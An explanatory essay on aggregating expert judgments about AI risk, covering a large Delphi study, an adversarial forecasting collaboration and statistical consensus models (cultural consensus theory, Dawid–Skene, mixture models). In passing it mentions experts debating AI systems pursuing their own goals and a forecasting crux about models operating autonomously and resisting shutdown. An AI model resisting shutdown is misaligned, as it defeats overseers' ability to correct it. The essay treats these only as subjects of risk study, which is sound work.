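*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest Delphi study of AI risk. It recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and asked them about 24 risks, from discriminatory decisions to systems that pursue their own goals. The risks come from the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Participants needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial publications on AI governance and risks.

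The researchers emailed people from a database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, opened a public form where experts could volunteer, and approached others through professional networks. They could track responses only for the emails and nominations, through which 163 of 826 invitees (20%) took part. The remaining hundred or so participants apparently came through the form and the networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than the field as a whole. Only nine participants said they worked at a frontier AI company, while 102 worked at universities.

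The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October and again in November, they saw how the whole panel had answered, along with anonymous comments, and could revise their own ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. Each expert rated the severity of only those risks on which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency in AI systems.

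To rate the severity of each risk, each expert distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm it might cause within five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy on a global scale. Experts did this once assuming that governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they take "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones. Without new measures, the mean probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With the pragmatic measures, it was above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24. The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

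| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Catastrophic, no new measures | Catastrophic, pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

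The count of 18 is uncertain. The interval for false information extends below 10%, and Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks across that threshold. The count also doesn't imply that a catastrophe is likely. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but they are not independent. For instance, a cyberattack with a powerful AI system could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The researchers did not ask for the joint probability.

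These figures are also means, with the weaknesses that means have in divided panels. The confidence intervals give a rough idea of how divided the experts were. The interval for dangerous capabilities is 9.5 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 2.4 points. If all 120 experts who claimed the expertise gave a rating, multiplying by the square root of 120 gives a standard deviation of 26 to 27 points, which is more than the mean of 21.5%. Since no answer can be below zero, many experts must have answered well below the mean and some must have given very high figures. A panel in which 30% of the members answer 60% and the rest answer 5% would have the same mean and a standard deviation of 25 points. A smooth distribution with a long upper tail could also produce these figures, so they don't prove that there are two camps, but few of the experts can have believed anything close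 to the mean.

### What counted as consensus

Experts also rated, on five-point scales, how vulnerable seven types of actor were to each risk and how responsible each was for addressing it. They rated the vulnerability of 14 economic sectors too. Saeri and colleagues declared a consensus on these ratings if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it, but the paper's supplement gives the second figure as 50%. If 55% of a panel answers 4 and 45% answers 3, everyone is within one point of the median, but only 55% are on it. The panel then has a consensus under the 50% threshold but not under the 60% one.

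Under the 90% condition, a panel can't reach consensus if a large camp is far from the median, so the panel described earlier, with 80% answering 5 and 20% answering 2, would fail. The condition about the median is easier to meet at the ends of the scale. When the median is 5, more than half the answers must be 5, because there is nothing higher, so the 50% version is satisfied automatically, which isn't true when the median is 3. This may partly explain why 81% of the ratings of actors' vulnerability with a median of 5 reached consensus, compared with only 14% of those with a median of 3. However, the 90% condition is harder to meet when the median is 5, because only answers of 4 and 5 count, so some of the difference is probably real agreement about who is most exposed.

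The researchers did not apply the rule to severity. An expert who gives a 40% chance to substantial harm, 30% to severe harm and 20% to a catastrophe has no single rating to compare with a median, and requiring one would hide the expert's uncertainty. The researchers sensibly published average distributions instead, so the study's best-known result, the 18 risks at 10% or more, is not a consensus finding.

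All 272 experts could also pick up to three risks that worried them most, including risks outside their own expertise. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8% of them, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. If everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each would have received 12.5%, so even the top risk was picked only about twice as often as by chance.

### What changed between the rounds

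The experts' written comments give some idea of how they reacted to each other. One expert raised the rating for governments and regulators to "highly responsible" for unequal performance across groups, after concluding that market incentives had not corrected biased algorithms. Another raised the ratings for how vulnerable some developers and companies are to false information, because they might face lawsuits and fines. Others kept their ratings after seeing the group's answer. An expert who thought every kind of actor highly vulnerable to false information wrote "I stand by my rating", and another called it "wrong-headed" to make model developers responsible for security flaws. Saeri and colleagues chose the comments as typical examples of reasoning, so we cannot tell from them which reaction was more common or how much the ratings changed.

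The survey software filled in each expert's earlier answers in later rounds. This saved time but made keeping an answer easier than changing it, so an unchanged answer could mean that the expert had reconsidered and still agreed with it, or had just clicked through.

Some of the remaining disagreement was about what the questions meant. One expert accepted that security attacks harm users but argued that users are not "exposed" to them, since the attacks hit developers and the companies that deploy AI. On the severity scale, one expert reached the catastrophic level by adding up the worldwide cost of scams, which has little in common with an event that kills a million people.

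Other disagreements look more like camps. In the last round, experts rating the risk of AI systems pursuing their own goals could read twelve comments and an AI-generated summary of them. Some commenters thought such behavior was unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic", and others found it implausible for the current kind of system. This split resembles the one Field found between people who see AI as an uncontrollable agent and people who see it as a controllable tool.

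Saeri and colleagues think more evidence could settle disagreements about who is vulnerable, but that disagreements about who is responsible depend largely on values. On severity, experts differed most over the probability of the worst outcomes, and there are no historical rates for risks such as misalignment. The researchers write that the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves" these disagreements, and suggest that adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree, may do better.

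### Four months of argument

Direct argument barely moved either side in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where participants exchanged reasons for four months. Karger and colleagues point out that this would be puzzling if the participants were ideal Bayesian reasoners, who treat a colleague's opinion as evidence. If two equally careful experts say 3% and 0.4%, one of them probably knows something the other doesn't, and their estimates should end up close together after enough exchanges. Participants apparently did not treat one another's opinions this way. Karger and colleagues also found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts would be, and someone who thinks most colleagues already agree has less reason to reconsider.

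Two people who agree about all the evidence can still reach different conclusions if they started from very different assumptions, and much of the dispute about AI concerns what a wholly new kind of system would do. A persistent gap therefore does not by itself show that either side reasoned badly. It does show that exchanging reasons, the part of Delphi most likely to pass on real information, failed to bring these two groups together.

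### Eleven against eleven

The Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the tournament, followed it with an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by people in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap between the groups is not evidence of how divided the field is, and the participants' views were probably harder to change than most people's.

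Participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with world output below $1 trillion a year or a population below one million. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

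| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group (median) | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group (median) | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Mean of the two | 12.6% | 10.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.8% | 1.7% |

The gap between the camps' estimates shrank by a fifth in percentage points, and the ratio between them fell from 250 to 167. Events outside the project explain some of this modest change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The two ways of averaging still differ by a factor of six, so the choice between them still matters.

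The project did make it less likely that the gap came from lack of effort, given the hours participants spent, or from misunderstanding, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

The participants then searched for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether ARC Evals, an organisation that tests AI systems and is now called METR, would find by then that these systems could operate autonomously and resist shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

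A question can matter a great deal to each expert and still do little to narrow the gap between them. For example, a concerned expert might put the risk at 25% and give some event a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate falls to 6.2%, and otherwise it rises to 29.7%. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% might also give the event a 20% chance but update in the opposite direction, to 3.37% if it happens and 0.41% if it doesn't. The two experts are 24 points apart now. They have a 20% chance of ending up 2.8 points apart and an 80% chance of ending up 29.3 points apart, so the expected gap is still 24 points.

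This happens because each person's present estimate is already the average of their two possible future ones, weighted by how likely they think each is. If both give the event the same probability, the gap they should expect afterwards can never be smaller than the present one. The expected gap can shrink only if they disagree about how likely the event is. Suppose the sceptic thinks it 80% likely and would react to each outcome as before, which makes the sceptic's present estimate 2.8%. The pair is then 22 points apart, and an observer who gives the event even odds, midway between their two probabilities, expects the gap to fall to 16 points. The small gain from the ARC Evals question therefore suggests that the camps did not differ enough about the near future, or did not think it told them enough about 2100, for any result by 2030 to bring them together.

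The sceptics look less sceptical about the long run. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a broader range of harms, including large falls in population and very low human well-being, the median probability was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Most sceptics apparently expected powerful AI to take much longer to arrive and thought society would respond better to its dangers. They also doubted that AI systems would commonly develop goals that lead to extinction, or that even an advanced AI could easily kill everyone. One sceptic wrote that a 1% risk is high.

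These positions came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the history of species, in which the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of others. It is hard to think of a test before 2030 that would show which starting point is the better guide to 2100.

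One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. The institute thinks this is probably because participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence, though some may defer to people they respect. Either way, they were prepared to learn from the judgment of people they already trusted, while eight weeks with the other camp had changed their views very little.

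## How can agreement among experts show who knows more?

Since debate leaves the camps far apart, whoever combines their answers still has to decide how much weight to give each person's. Organisers could give more weight to the experts who answer more questions correctly, but for most questions about AI risk they have no list of correct answers to check against. Anthropologists have the same difficulty when they ask villagers to name the varieties of a crop without knowing the right names or which villagers know them.

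Cultural consensus theory is a way of marking a test without an answer key. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, observed that tennis players mostly give the same answers to questions about tennis because they know the answers, while people who have never played guess and disagree. Someone who often agrees with the others therefore probably knows more. Their model uses the pattern of agreement to infer the answers the group appears to share, which become the answer key. It also estimates each respondent's competence, which is the chance that the respondent knows the answer in the key.

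The inference needs strong assumptions. One is that a single answer key applies to everybody. Another is conditional independence, which means that, given the right answer, one respondent's mistake on a question doesn't change the chance that another gets it wrong. The model also assumes that each person's competence is the same on every question, which amounts to assuming that all the questions are equally hard.

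### From match rates to competence

On a true-false question, a respondent with competence *D* knows the answer with probability *D* and otherwise flips a coin. The chance of a right answer is therefore *D* + (1 − *D*)/2, or (1 + *D*)/2. Someone with a competence of 0.7 gets 85% of the answers right.

Two respondents with competences *D*₁ and *D*₂ both know the answer with probability *D*₁*D*₂, and then they always match. In every other case at least one of them is flipping a coin, and a coin matches the other person's answer half the time. Their match rate *M*, the share of questions on which they give the same answer, should therefore be

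*M* = *D*₁*D*₂ + (1 − *D*₁*D*₂)/2, which rearranges to 2*M* − 1 = *D*₁*D*₂

Anyone can count how often two respondents' answers match without knowing which answers are correct. The unknowns are how much each respondent knows. One pair gives one equation with two unknowns, which is not enough, but three respondents form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknowns.

Suppose experts A and B agree on 70% of the questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The products of each pair's competences are then 0.40, 0.32 and 0.24. The square of A's competence is the product for A and B times the product for A and C, divided by the product for B and C. This is 0.40 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.533, so A's competence is 0.73. Dividing 0.40 and 0.32 by 0.73 gives 0.55 for B and 0.44 for C.

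Each expert's competence then determines how much their answers count. By Bayes' rule, a "true" from an expert with competence *D* multiplies the odds that the statement is true by (1 + *D*)/(1 − *D*), which is the expert's chance of being right divided by their chance of being wrong. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each expert's vote has weight log((1 + *D*)/(1 − *D*)).

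| Expert | Competence | Chance of a right answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.73 | 87% | 1.86 |
| B | 0.55 | 77% | 1.23 |
| C | 0.44 | 72% | 0.94 |

If A says "true" and the other two say "false", B and C outvote A with a combined weight of 2.17. Their answer has a 58% probability of being correct under the model. A head count would pick the same answer but could not show how close the decision was. If A's competence were 0.9, A's weight would be 2.94 and A would outvote both.

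These estimates are unreliable with only three people. If the test has 50 questions, the match rates above correspond to 35, 33 and 31 matches, and chance can move such counts up or down by about three. If B and C had matched on two more questions, A and B would have tied at an estimated competence of 0.63, with C at 0.51. Larger groups help because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people. Forty-one respondents form 820 pairs, and the researchers pick the 41 competences that come closest to satisfying all 820 equations.

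### Tests against a known key

Romney and colleagues tried the method on exactly that many university students, who answered 40 true-false questions of general knowledge. The researchers had the correct answers but left them out of the calculation. The estimated competences correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores, corrected for guessing, and the inferred answer key was right on 39 of the 40 questions.

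The exception was the false statement that an actor named Burton played Spartacus, which most of the students thought was true. With 41 respondents, the model's probabilities were all very close to 0 or 1, so it gave this statement a probability near 1 of being true. Romney and colleagues write, "We can never guard against such errors completely".

They also ran the model on only four students, two strong and two weak, and it still got 37 of the 40 questions right. It gave 28 answers a probability of at least 99%, and all of those were correct. One of the six answers it gave 98% was wrong, as were two of the three it gave 82%. By their calculation, nine people with an average competence of 0.7 are enough to settle 95% of a set of true-false questions with 99% confidence. With an average competence of 0.5, it takes 23. These panels are far smaller than most surveys would use, but the calculation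 is only valid if all the assumptions hold.

In these tests people agreed mostly because they knew the facts, but people can also agree because they share a belief. In urban Guatemala, 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and non-contagious ones. They agreed so well that the model estimated their average competence at 0.82 and assigned every disease to one side with more than 99.99% confidence. But polio is contagious, and 17 of the 24 had called it non-contagious, so the model's key is almost certainly wrong about it. The key would still serve an anthropologist who wants to know what people in the town believe, but it would seriously mislead a health official who took it for medical fact.

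Competence is therefore narrower than expertise. *Cultural Consensus Theory for the evaluation of patients' mental health scores* (Van den Bergh, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2020) points out that it is relative to the consensus. If left-leaning people fill in a political questionnaire, the most competent respondent is the one who most reliably gives the left's answers. By the same logic, the most competent member of an AI panel is the one whose answers are most typical of the panel. A researcher who had understood something the rest of the field had missed would get a low competence score and little weight.

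*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) notes that consensus models do not work on a single question, because they estimate who knows more from answers to a whole set of questions on one topic. To use one to judge the chance of extinction by 2100, an analyst would have to ask the panel dozens of related questions and assume that people who are good at those are equally good at the extinction question.

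### Probabilities instead of true and false

Experts on AI risk mostly give probabilities. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, extended the model to such answers by working with log odds. Each question *k* has a value *T*ₖ in the key. A respondent *i* first forms a private impression of it, which is *T*ₖ plus a random error. The standard deviation of the error is *E*ᵢ × λₖ, where *E*ᵢ is large for people who know little and λₖ is large for difficult questions. The respondent then reports

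answer = *a*ᵢ × impression + *b*ᵢ

The numbers *a* and *b* describe how a person uses the scale. A positive *b* shifts all of their answers up, and an *a* below 1 squeezes them together.

Anders and colleagues give the example of a person who judges how dangerously radioactive three kinds of fish are. The answer key is 10%, 30% and 80%, and the person has an *a* of 0.75 and a *b* of 1.5. Without random error, this person would answer 46%, 70% and 93%. These answers are all too high, but they are in the right order and regularly spaced, so once the model has estimated *a* and *b* it can recover the original three figures exactly. The model can therefore rate a habitual exaggerator as very competent, but not someone whose answers are erratic, even if they are right on average.

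After this correction, the best estimate of the key is an average of the respondents' log odds, weighted by 1/*E*². If two experts have *E* values of 0.5 and 1, their weights are 4 to 1, and corrected answers of 10% and 30%, respectively, combine to 12.7%. The difficulty λ is the same for everyone on a given question, so it drops out of these weights. It does affect the estimates of competence, because a large error on an easy question lowers a person's estimated competence more than the same error on a hard one.

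This version uses correlations instead of match rates. If there is a single answer key, the correlation between two people's answers across all the questions equals the product of their correlations with the key. Analysts can therefore solve for each person's correlation with the key just as they solved for A, B and C.

Correcting for response habits causes trouble when there are camps. If everybody's answers were shifted upwards by the same amount, the data would not show it, so the analyst has to fix the average shift at zero. Suppose 11 experts say 20% and 11 say 0.12%, and the two sides are equally far apart in log odds on every other question. The model can treat this real disagreement about the world as a difference in how people use the scale, with the first 11 shifting their answers up by 2.67 in log odds and the others shifting theirs down by 2.67. If the experts are equally competent,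 the answer key is then 1.7%, the same as the geometric mean of odds. Correlations would not expose the mistake, because adding a constant to all of a person's answers leaves their correlations with other people unchanged.

### Ranges as answers

*The Interval Consensus Model* (Kloft, Siepe and Heck, 2025) presents a version for answers that consist of a lower and an upper bound, which LEAP also collects. The answer key is then also a range. For the word "often", it might run from 60% to 80%. Kloft's earlier paper, *The interval truth model*, presented the model under that name and mentioned risk assessment as one of its uses.

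The model divides the scale from 0 to 100% into the part below the range, the range itself and the part above. The ratio of the lowest part to the highest gives the range's location, and the ratio of the middle part to the geometric mean of the other two gives its width. On this measure, a range from 80% to 90% is wider than one from 40% to 50%, because there is less room near the end of the scale. The model assigns each respondent one competence for locations and another for widths, along with tendencies to place ranges too high or too low and to make them too wide or too narrow.

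Kloft and colleagues applied the model to 209 people, mostly psychology students, who gave ranges for 16 expressions of probability. The model's range for "fifty-fifty chance" was narrow and centred on 50%. Its ranges for "never" and "always" were close to the ends of the scale, while careless answers pulled the medians for these words towards the middle. In simulations, the model also did better than simple means and medians, but it had an advantage it would not have with real data because the simulated answers came from the model itself.

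The simulations are more useful for deciding how many questions to ask a panel. With ten respondents, the correlation between people's estimated and true competence for locations was 0.71 with 20 questions and 0.80 with 40. Kloft and colleagues recommend more than 20 questions when the main goal is to identify who is competent.

This version can distort very small probabilities. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so when someone's range touches an end of the scale, the researchers add 0.01 to each of the three parts and rescale them. This barely changes a range of 60% to 80%, but it turns lower bounds of 0.01% and 0.12% into 0.98% and 1.09%, so a twelvefold difference between two experts on extinction would almost disappear. Anyone using the model for AI risk would need a much smaller constant or a rule against answers of zero. The model also estimates only a range, not where the best guess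 lies within it.

### An error table for each rater

Statisticians tackled a similar problem in medicine a few years before Romney and colleagues. When several doctors record the same patient's history, their records can differ, and often nobody knows which one is right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates anyway. They used a latent-class model, in which the analyst infers each item's true category (the latent class) from patterns of answers because nobody observes it directly.

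The model gives every rater an error table, which lists the chance that the rater will use each possible label for each true category. The same label can therefore mean different things from different raters. Suppose an alarmed rater and a reserved rater sort AI incidents into severe and not severe. The alarmed rater says "severe" for 95% of the severe incidents but also for 60% of the others. The reserved rater says it for 70% of the severe incidents and only 10% of the others.

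| Rater | "Severe" when it is | "Severe" when it is not | Effect of "severe" on the odds | Effect of "not severe" on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 95% | 60% | × 1.6 | ÷ 8 |
| Reserved | 70% | 10% | × 7 | ÷ 3 |

How much a label changes the probability that an incident is severe depends on the chance of hearing that label if the incident is severe, divided by the chance of hearing it if it is not. If 20% of incidents are severe, the label "severe" raises the probability to only 28% when it comes from the alarmed rater, but to 64% when it comes from the reserved rater. The label "not severe" lowers the probability to 3% from the alarmed rater and 8% from the reserved rater, so the alarmed rater's labels are informative mainly when they are "not severe".

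With such tables, a minority can outweigh a majority. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), category 1 applies to 20% of items, so its odds start at 0.25. Two raters choose category 1, which multiplies the odds by 1.9 and 2.2. A third chooses category 2, a label this rater gives to 10% of category 1 items and 80% of category 2 items, so this choice divides the odds by 8. The final odds are 0.127, so the answer that two of the three raters gave has a probability of 11%. If a rater uses a label equally often whatever the true category is, that label doesn't change the odds.

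### How the tables come out of the votes

An analyst who knew the true categories could fill in the error tables by counting, and one who had the tables could work out the true categories with Bayes' rule. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", starts with a rough guess at the categories and alternates between these two calculations until the results stop changing.

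Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each label twenty incident reports. Ana and Ben agree on all of them, calling ten severe and ten not severe. Cara agrees with them on sixteen, but she labels two of their severe reports "not severe" and two of their non-severe reports "severe".

The analyst first sets the probability that a report is severe to the share of experts who call it severe. A report that Ana and Ben call severe and Cara doesn't gets 2/3, and one that only Cara calls severe gets 1/3. Over all twenty reports, the probabilities add up to ten severe ones. Ana and Ben both call ten reports severe, eight that Cara also calls severe and two with a probability of 2/3 each. Those ten probabilities add up to 9.33, so Ana and Ben each spot 93% of the severe reports and wrongly call 7% of the others severe. Cara spots 87% and wrongly calls 13% of the others severe.

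The analyst now uses these tables to reconsider the disputed reports. For a report that Ana and Ben call severe, each of their labels multiplies the odds by 14 and Cara's divides them by 6.5. The odds come to about 30 to 1, and the probability that the report is severe rises from 67% to 97%. When the analyst counts again with the new probabilities, the estimated accuracy is 99% for Ana and Ben and 81% for Cara, and the probability for those reports rises above 99.9%. The estimates settle at 100% accuracy for Ana and Ben and 80% for Cara.

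The consensus model gives the same result. Ana and Ben match on 100% of the reports and Cara matches each of them on 80%, so the product of the two experts' competences is 1 for Ana and Ben and 0.6 for each pair that includes Cara. Ana and Ben therefore each have a competence of 1 and Cara has 0.6, which means she is right 80% of the time.

The votes fit equally well if Ana and Ben are always wrong, since swapping "severe" and "not severe" in the key and in all three error tables doesn't change the predicted votes. The usual solution is right only if most raters do better than chance. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that the model cannot separate truth from lies if too many raters always give the wrong answer. The consensus model rules out negative competence, and Romney and colleagues found it very sensitive to respondents who "know" incorrect answers.

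### What the two models estimate

| | Consensus model | Dawid–Skene model |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the answers | True or false, multiple choice, and in later versions probabilities or ranges | Fixed categories |
| What it infers about each question | The group's shared answer | The true category |
| What it infers about each respondent | Competence, sometimes with response habits | A full error table |
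| Numbers per respondent with five categories | 1 in the basic version | 20 |

On true-false questions, the basic consensus model is a special case of the Dawid–Skene model in which both categories are equally common and each person makes both kinds of mistake equally often. The consensus model therefore loses a lot of information about raters who make one kind of mistake much more often than the other. If 20% of incidents are severe, the alarmed rater is right only 51% of the time, which gives them a competence of 0.02 and almost no weight. Yet a "not severe" rating from this rater divides the odds that the incident is severe by 8.

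A consensus model can fix this by also estimating how people guess. In this model, the alarmed rater knows the answer 35% of the time and otherwise says "severe" 92% of the time, which produces the 95% and 60% in the table. The reserved rater knows it 60% of the time and otherwise says "severe" 25% of the time. With two categories, a rater's competence and guessing habit together give the same information as the error table.

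The full error table is harder to estimate with more categories. On a five-point scale, the analyst would have to estimate 20 error rates for each rater, and someone who rates 24 items supplies only 24 answers. If none of those items belongs in the top category, the analyst has no data for that row of the table, which matters most for AI catastrophes.

The categories can also misdescribe the problem. *AGORA* (2026), a paper on combining scores from AI judges, notes that the Dawid–Skene model is misspecified when the underlying quality is continuous. The severity of an incident is probably continuous, as is the probability of a catastrophe. The continuous consensus model is therefore the more natural choice when experts state probabilities.

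The models also have different aims. Anders and colleagues contrast the search for a cultural truth with the search for the ground truth that forecasters want, and Dawid and Skene wanted to find the patient's real condition. But both models use the same kind of votes, so if everyone shares a mistake, the "true" category in a Dawid–Skene analysis is wrong, just as the polio entry in the Guatemalan key is.

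### When people make the same mistakes

Ana and Ben may have agreed on all twenty reports because they are both excellent, or because they learned what "severe" means from the same newsletter. In the second case, their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. The votes would be identical in either case, and with three raters and two categories, analysts cannot test which explanation is correct. The models for both have just enough unknowns to fit the data perfectly, leaving no mismatch that could count against either one.

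Shared errors distort the result more in these models than in a simple vote, because they also raise the estimated competence of the experts who share them. Suppose seven experts are each right on 75% of a set of true-false questions. Four judge independently, but the other three rely on the same book and always give the same answer. The three match one another on every question, while every other pair matches on 62.5%. Fitting the consensus model to these match rates gives an estimated accuracy of 99% for each of the three and only 65% for each of the four. The model therefore gives each of the three a weight of 4.9 and each of the four a weight of 0.63.

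If the four say "true" and the three say "false", the model favors "false" by 14.7 to 2.5 and gives it a probability close to 1. But the three together provide only as much evidence as one expert, so the odds are 27 to 1 that the four are right. A plain majority vote would have picked the more likely answer.

Knowing each expert's error rate would not be enough to solve the problem. Suppose the organisers know that everyone is right 75% of the time, and only two independent experts oppose the three who share a book. Treating all five as independent gives odds of 3 to 1 for the three, but the three should count as one expert, which makes the odds 3 to 1 for the two. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) constructs a case with three raters in which a rule that assumes independence is nearly certain to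 pick the wrong label, even though it uses each rater's true error rates.

They also prove that adding raters need not improve accuracy. In one of their models, every rater does better than chance, but sometimes nearly all of them give the same wrong answer. A rule that assumes independence treats this agreement as overwhelming evidence, and its error rate stays constant however many raters join. A rule that accounts for the dependence between votes has an error rate that falls as the group grows. In some cases this rule is still a weighted vote, with the weights corrected for redundancy. But the analyst has to know or estimate how the experts' votes depend on one another, and even seven experts form 21 pairs.

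Experts who have had no contact with each other can still make the same errors, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and every expert is right on 95% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones, or 75% overall. Two experts then match on 90.5% of the easy questions and 50.5% of the hard ones, or 70.5% on average. From that rate of agreement, the model's estimate of each expert's accuracy is 82%. The estimate is too high by the same amount for every expert, so their ranking doesn't change. This fits Romney and colleagues' finding that the method withstands fairly large differences in difficulty.

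However, when three of these experts agree on a hard question, the model gives a 99% probability that they are right, but the correct figure is 65%. A panel on AI would have the same problem if it answered many questions about the next two years and a few about 2100, because its agreement on the near-term questions would make the model too confident in its answers about 2100. To deal with this kind of error, *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends the Dawid–Skene model to include each item's difficulty, how well it separates good raters from bad ones, and how easy it is to guess.

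Difficulty may account for only a small part of the overlap, however. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes,

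*n*ₑ = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation. For nine judges this gives 2.2, with a ceiling of 2.6 for larger panels. On the main set of 1,000 items, differences in difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

The panel was unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9% of them, compared with about 0.02% if its members had judged independently. The Dawid–Skene model scored 70.7% on this set, below the 72.0% for a majority vote. AI models may well be more alike than human experts, but Kohli estimates that ten human answers to the same items were worth only four to six independent ones.

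To calculate *r*, Kohli needed to know which answers were wrong. Nobody knows that for an AI risk panel, so the overlap in the experts' errors has to be estimated from other information, such as what they read, who trained them or how they joined the panel. Camps are an extreme case of this overlap. A consensus model with a single answer key can only treat the split between camps as one side knowing more than the other, or as a habit of giving high or low answers. Later consensus models can give each camp its own key.

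## What happens when there are two consensuses instead of one?

Suppose we fit a single answer key to a divided panel of ten people, six in one camp and four in another, who each answer forty true-false questions. Each camp has its own key, and every member departs from that key at random on 10% of the questions. The two keys give the same answer on twenty questions and opposite answers on the other twenty.

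Two members of the same camp match when both follow their key or both depart from it, which happens on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the questions. Their agreement is 0.64 after correcting for lucky matches with the single-key model's formula, 2*M* − 1. Members of different camps match on 82% of the questions where the keys coincide and 18% of the others. The keys coincide on half the questions, so members of different camps match on 50% overall. Their corrected agreement is therefore 0, the same as between two people flipping coins.

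To fit a single answer key, the analyst looks for ten competences whose pairwise products come as close as possible to the corrected agreement of all 45 pairs. Giving everybody a competence of 0.8 fits the 21 pairs within the camps but misses all 24 pairs that cross between them. The best compromise gives each of the six experts in the larger camp a competence of 0.8 and each of the four in the smaller camp a competence of 0, which misses only the six pairs inside the smaller camp. The model then gives the four no weight, and its answer key is the majority's, even though the four follow their own key as faithfully as the six follow theirs. If two of the six had belonged to the other camp, the two camps' competences would have swapped. In a divided panel, a competence score can therefore depend on recruitment as much as the median does.

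### The eigenvalue test

To check whether a panel like this one shares a single answer key, analysts customarily put the corrected agreements in a ten-by-ten table, with each person's squared competence on the diagonal. They then calculate the table's eigenvalues, which measure how much of the pattern each underlying factor accounts for. If all ten people shared a key, one eigenvalue would be 10 × 0.64 = 6.4 and the rest would be zero apart from noise. With camps of six and four, the leading eigenvalues are 6 × 0.64 = 3.84 and 4 × 0.64 = 2.56. By convention, analysts accept a single key only if the largest eigenvalue is at least three times the next one. The ratio here is 1.5, so the panel fails this test.

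A panel can pass the eigenvalue test and still be divided. When the keys are as different as these, the eigenvalue ratio equals the ratio of the camps' sizes, so a panel split fifteen to five passes, and the model treats the five consistent dissenters as knowing nothing. Camps with similar keys also pass. If the keys of the six and the four contradict each other on only eight of the forty questions, the eigenvalues are 5.19 and 1.21, a ratio of 4.3. The single-key model then gives the six a competence of 0.76 and the four 0.64, so the minority looks slightly less knowledgeable, with no sign that it has a view of its own. Anders and colleagues mention both small camps and highly correlated keys as exceptions to the rule that each extra key shows up as an extra factor.

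### A key for each camp

The remedy is a mixture model, which assumes that there are several answer keys and that each respondent follows one of them. The analyst estimates the keys, which key each respondent follows, and how competent each respondent is by the standard of their own camp. Royce Anders and William Batchelder published a version for true-false answers in 2012. One for continuous answers, such as probabilities, followed in 2014, and one for ordered ratings, such as a scale from 1 to 5, appeared in print in 2015. *Consensus Analysis for Populations With Latent Subgroups*, by Anders, Alario and Batchelder, presents a software package that fits all three.

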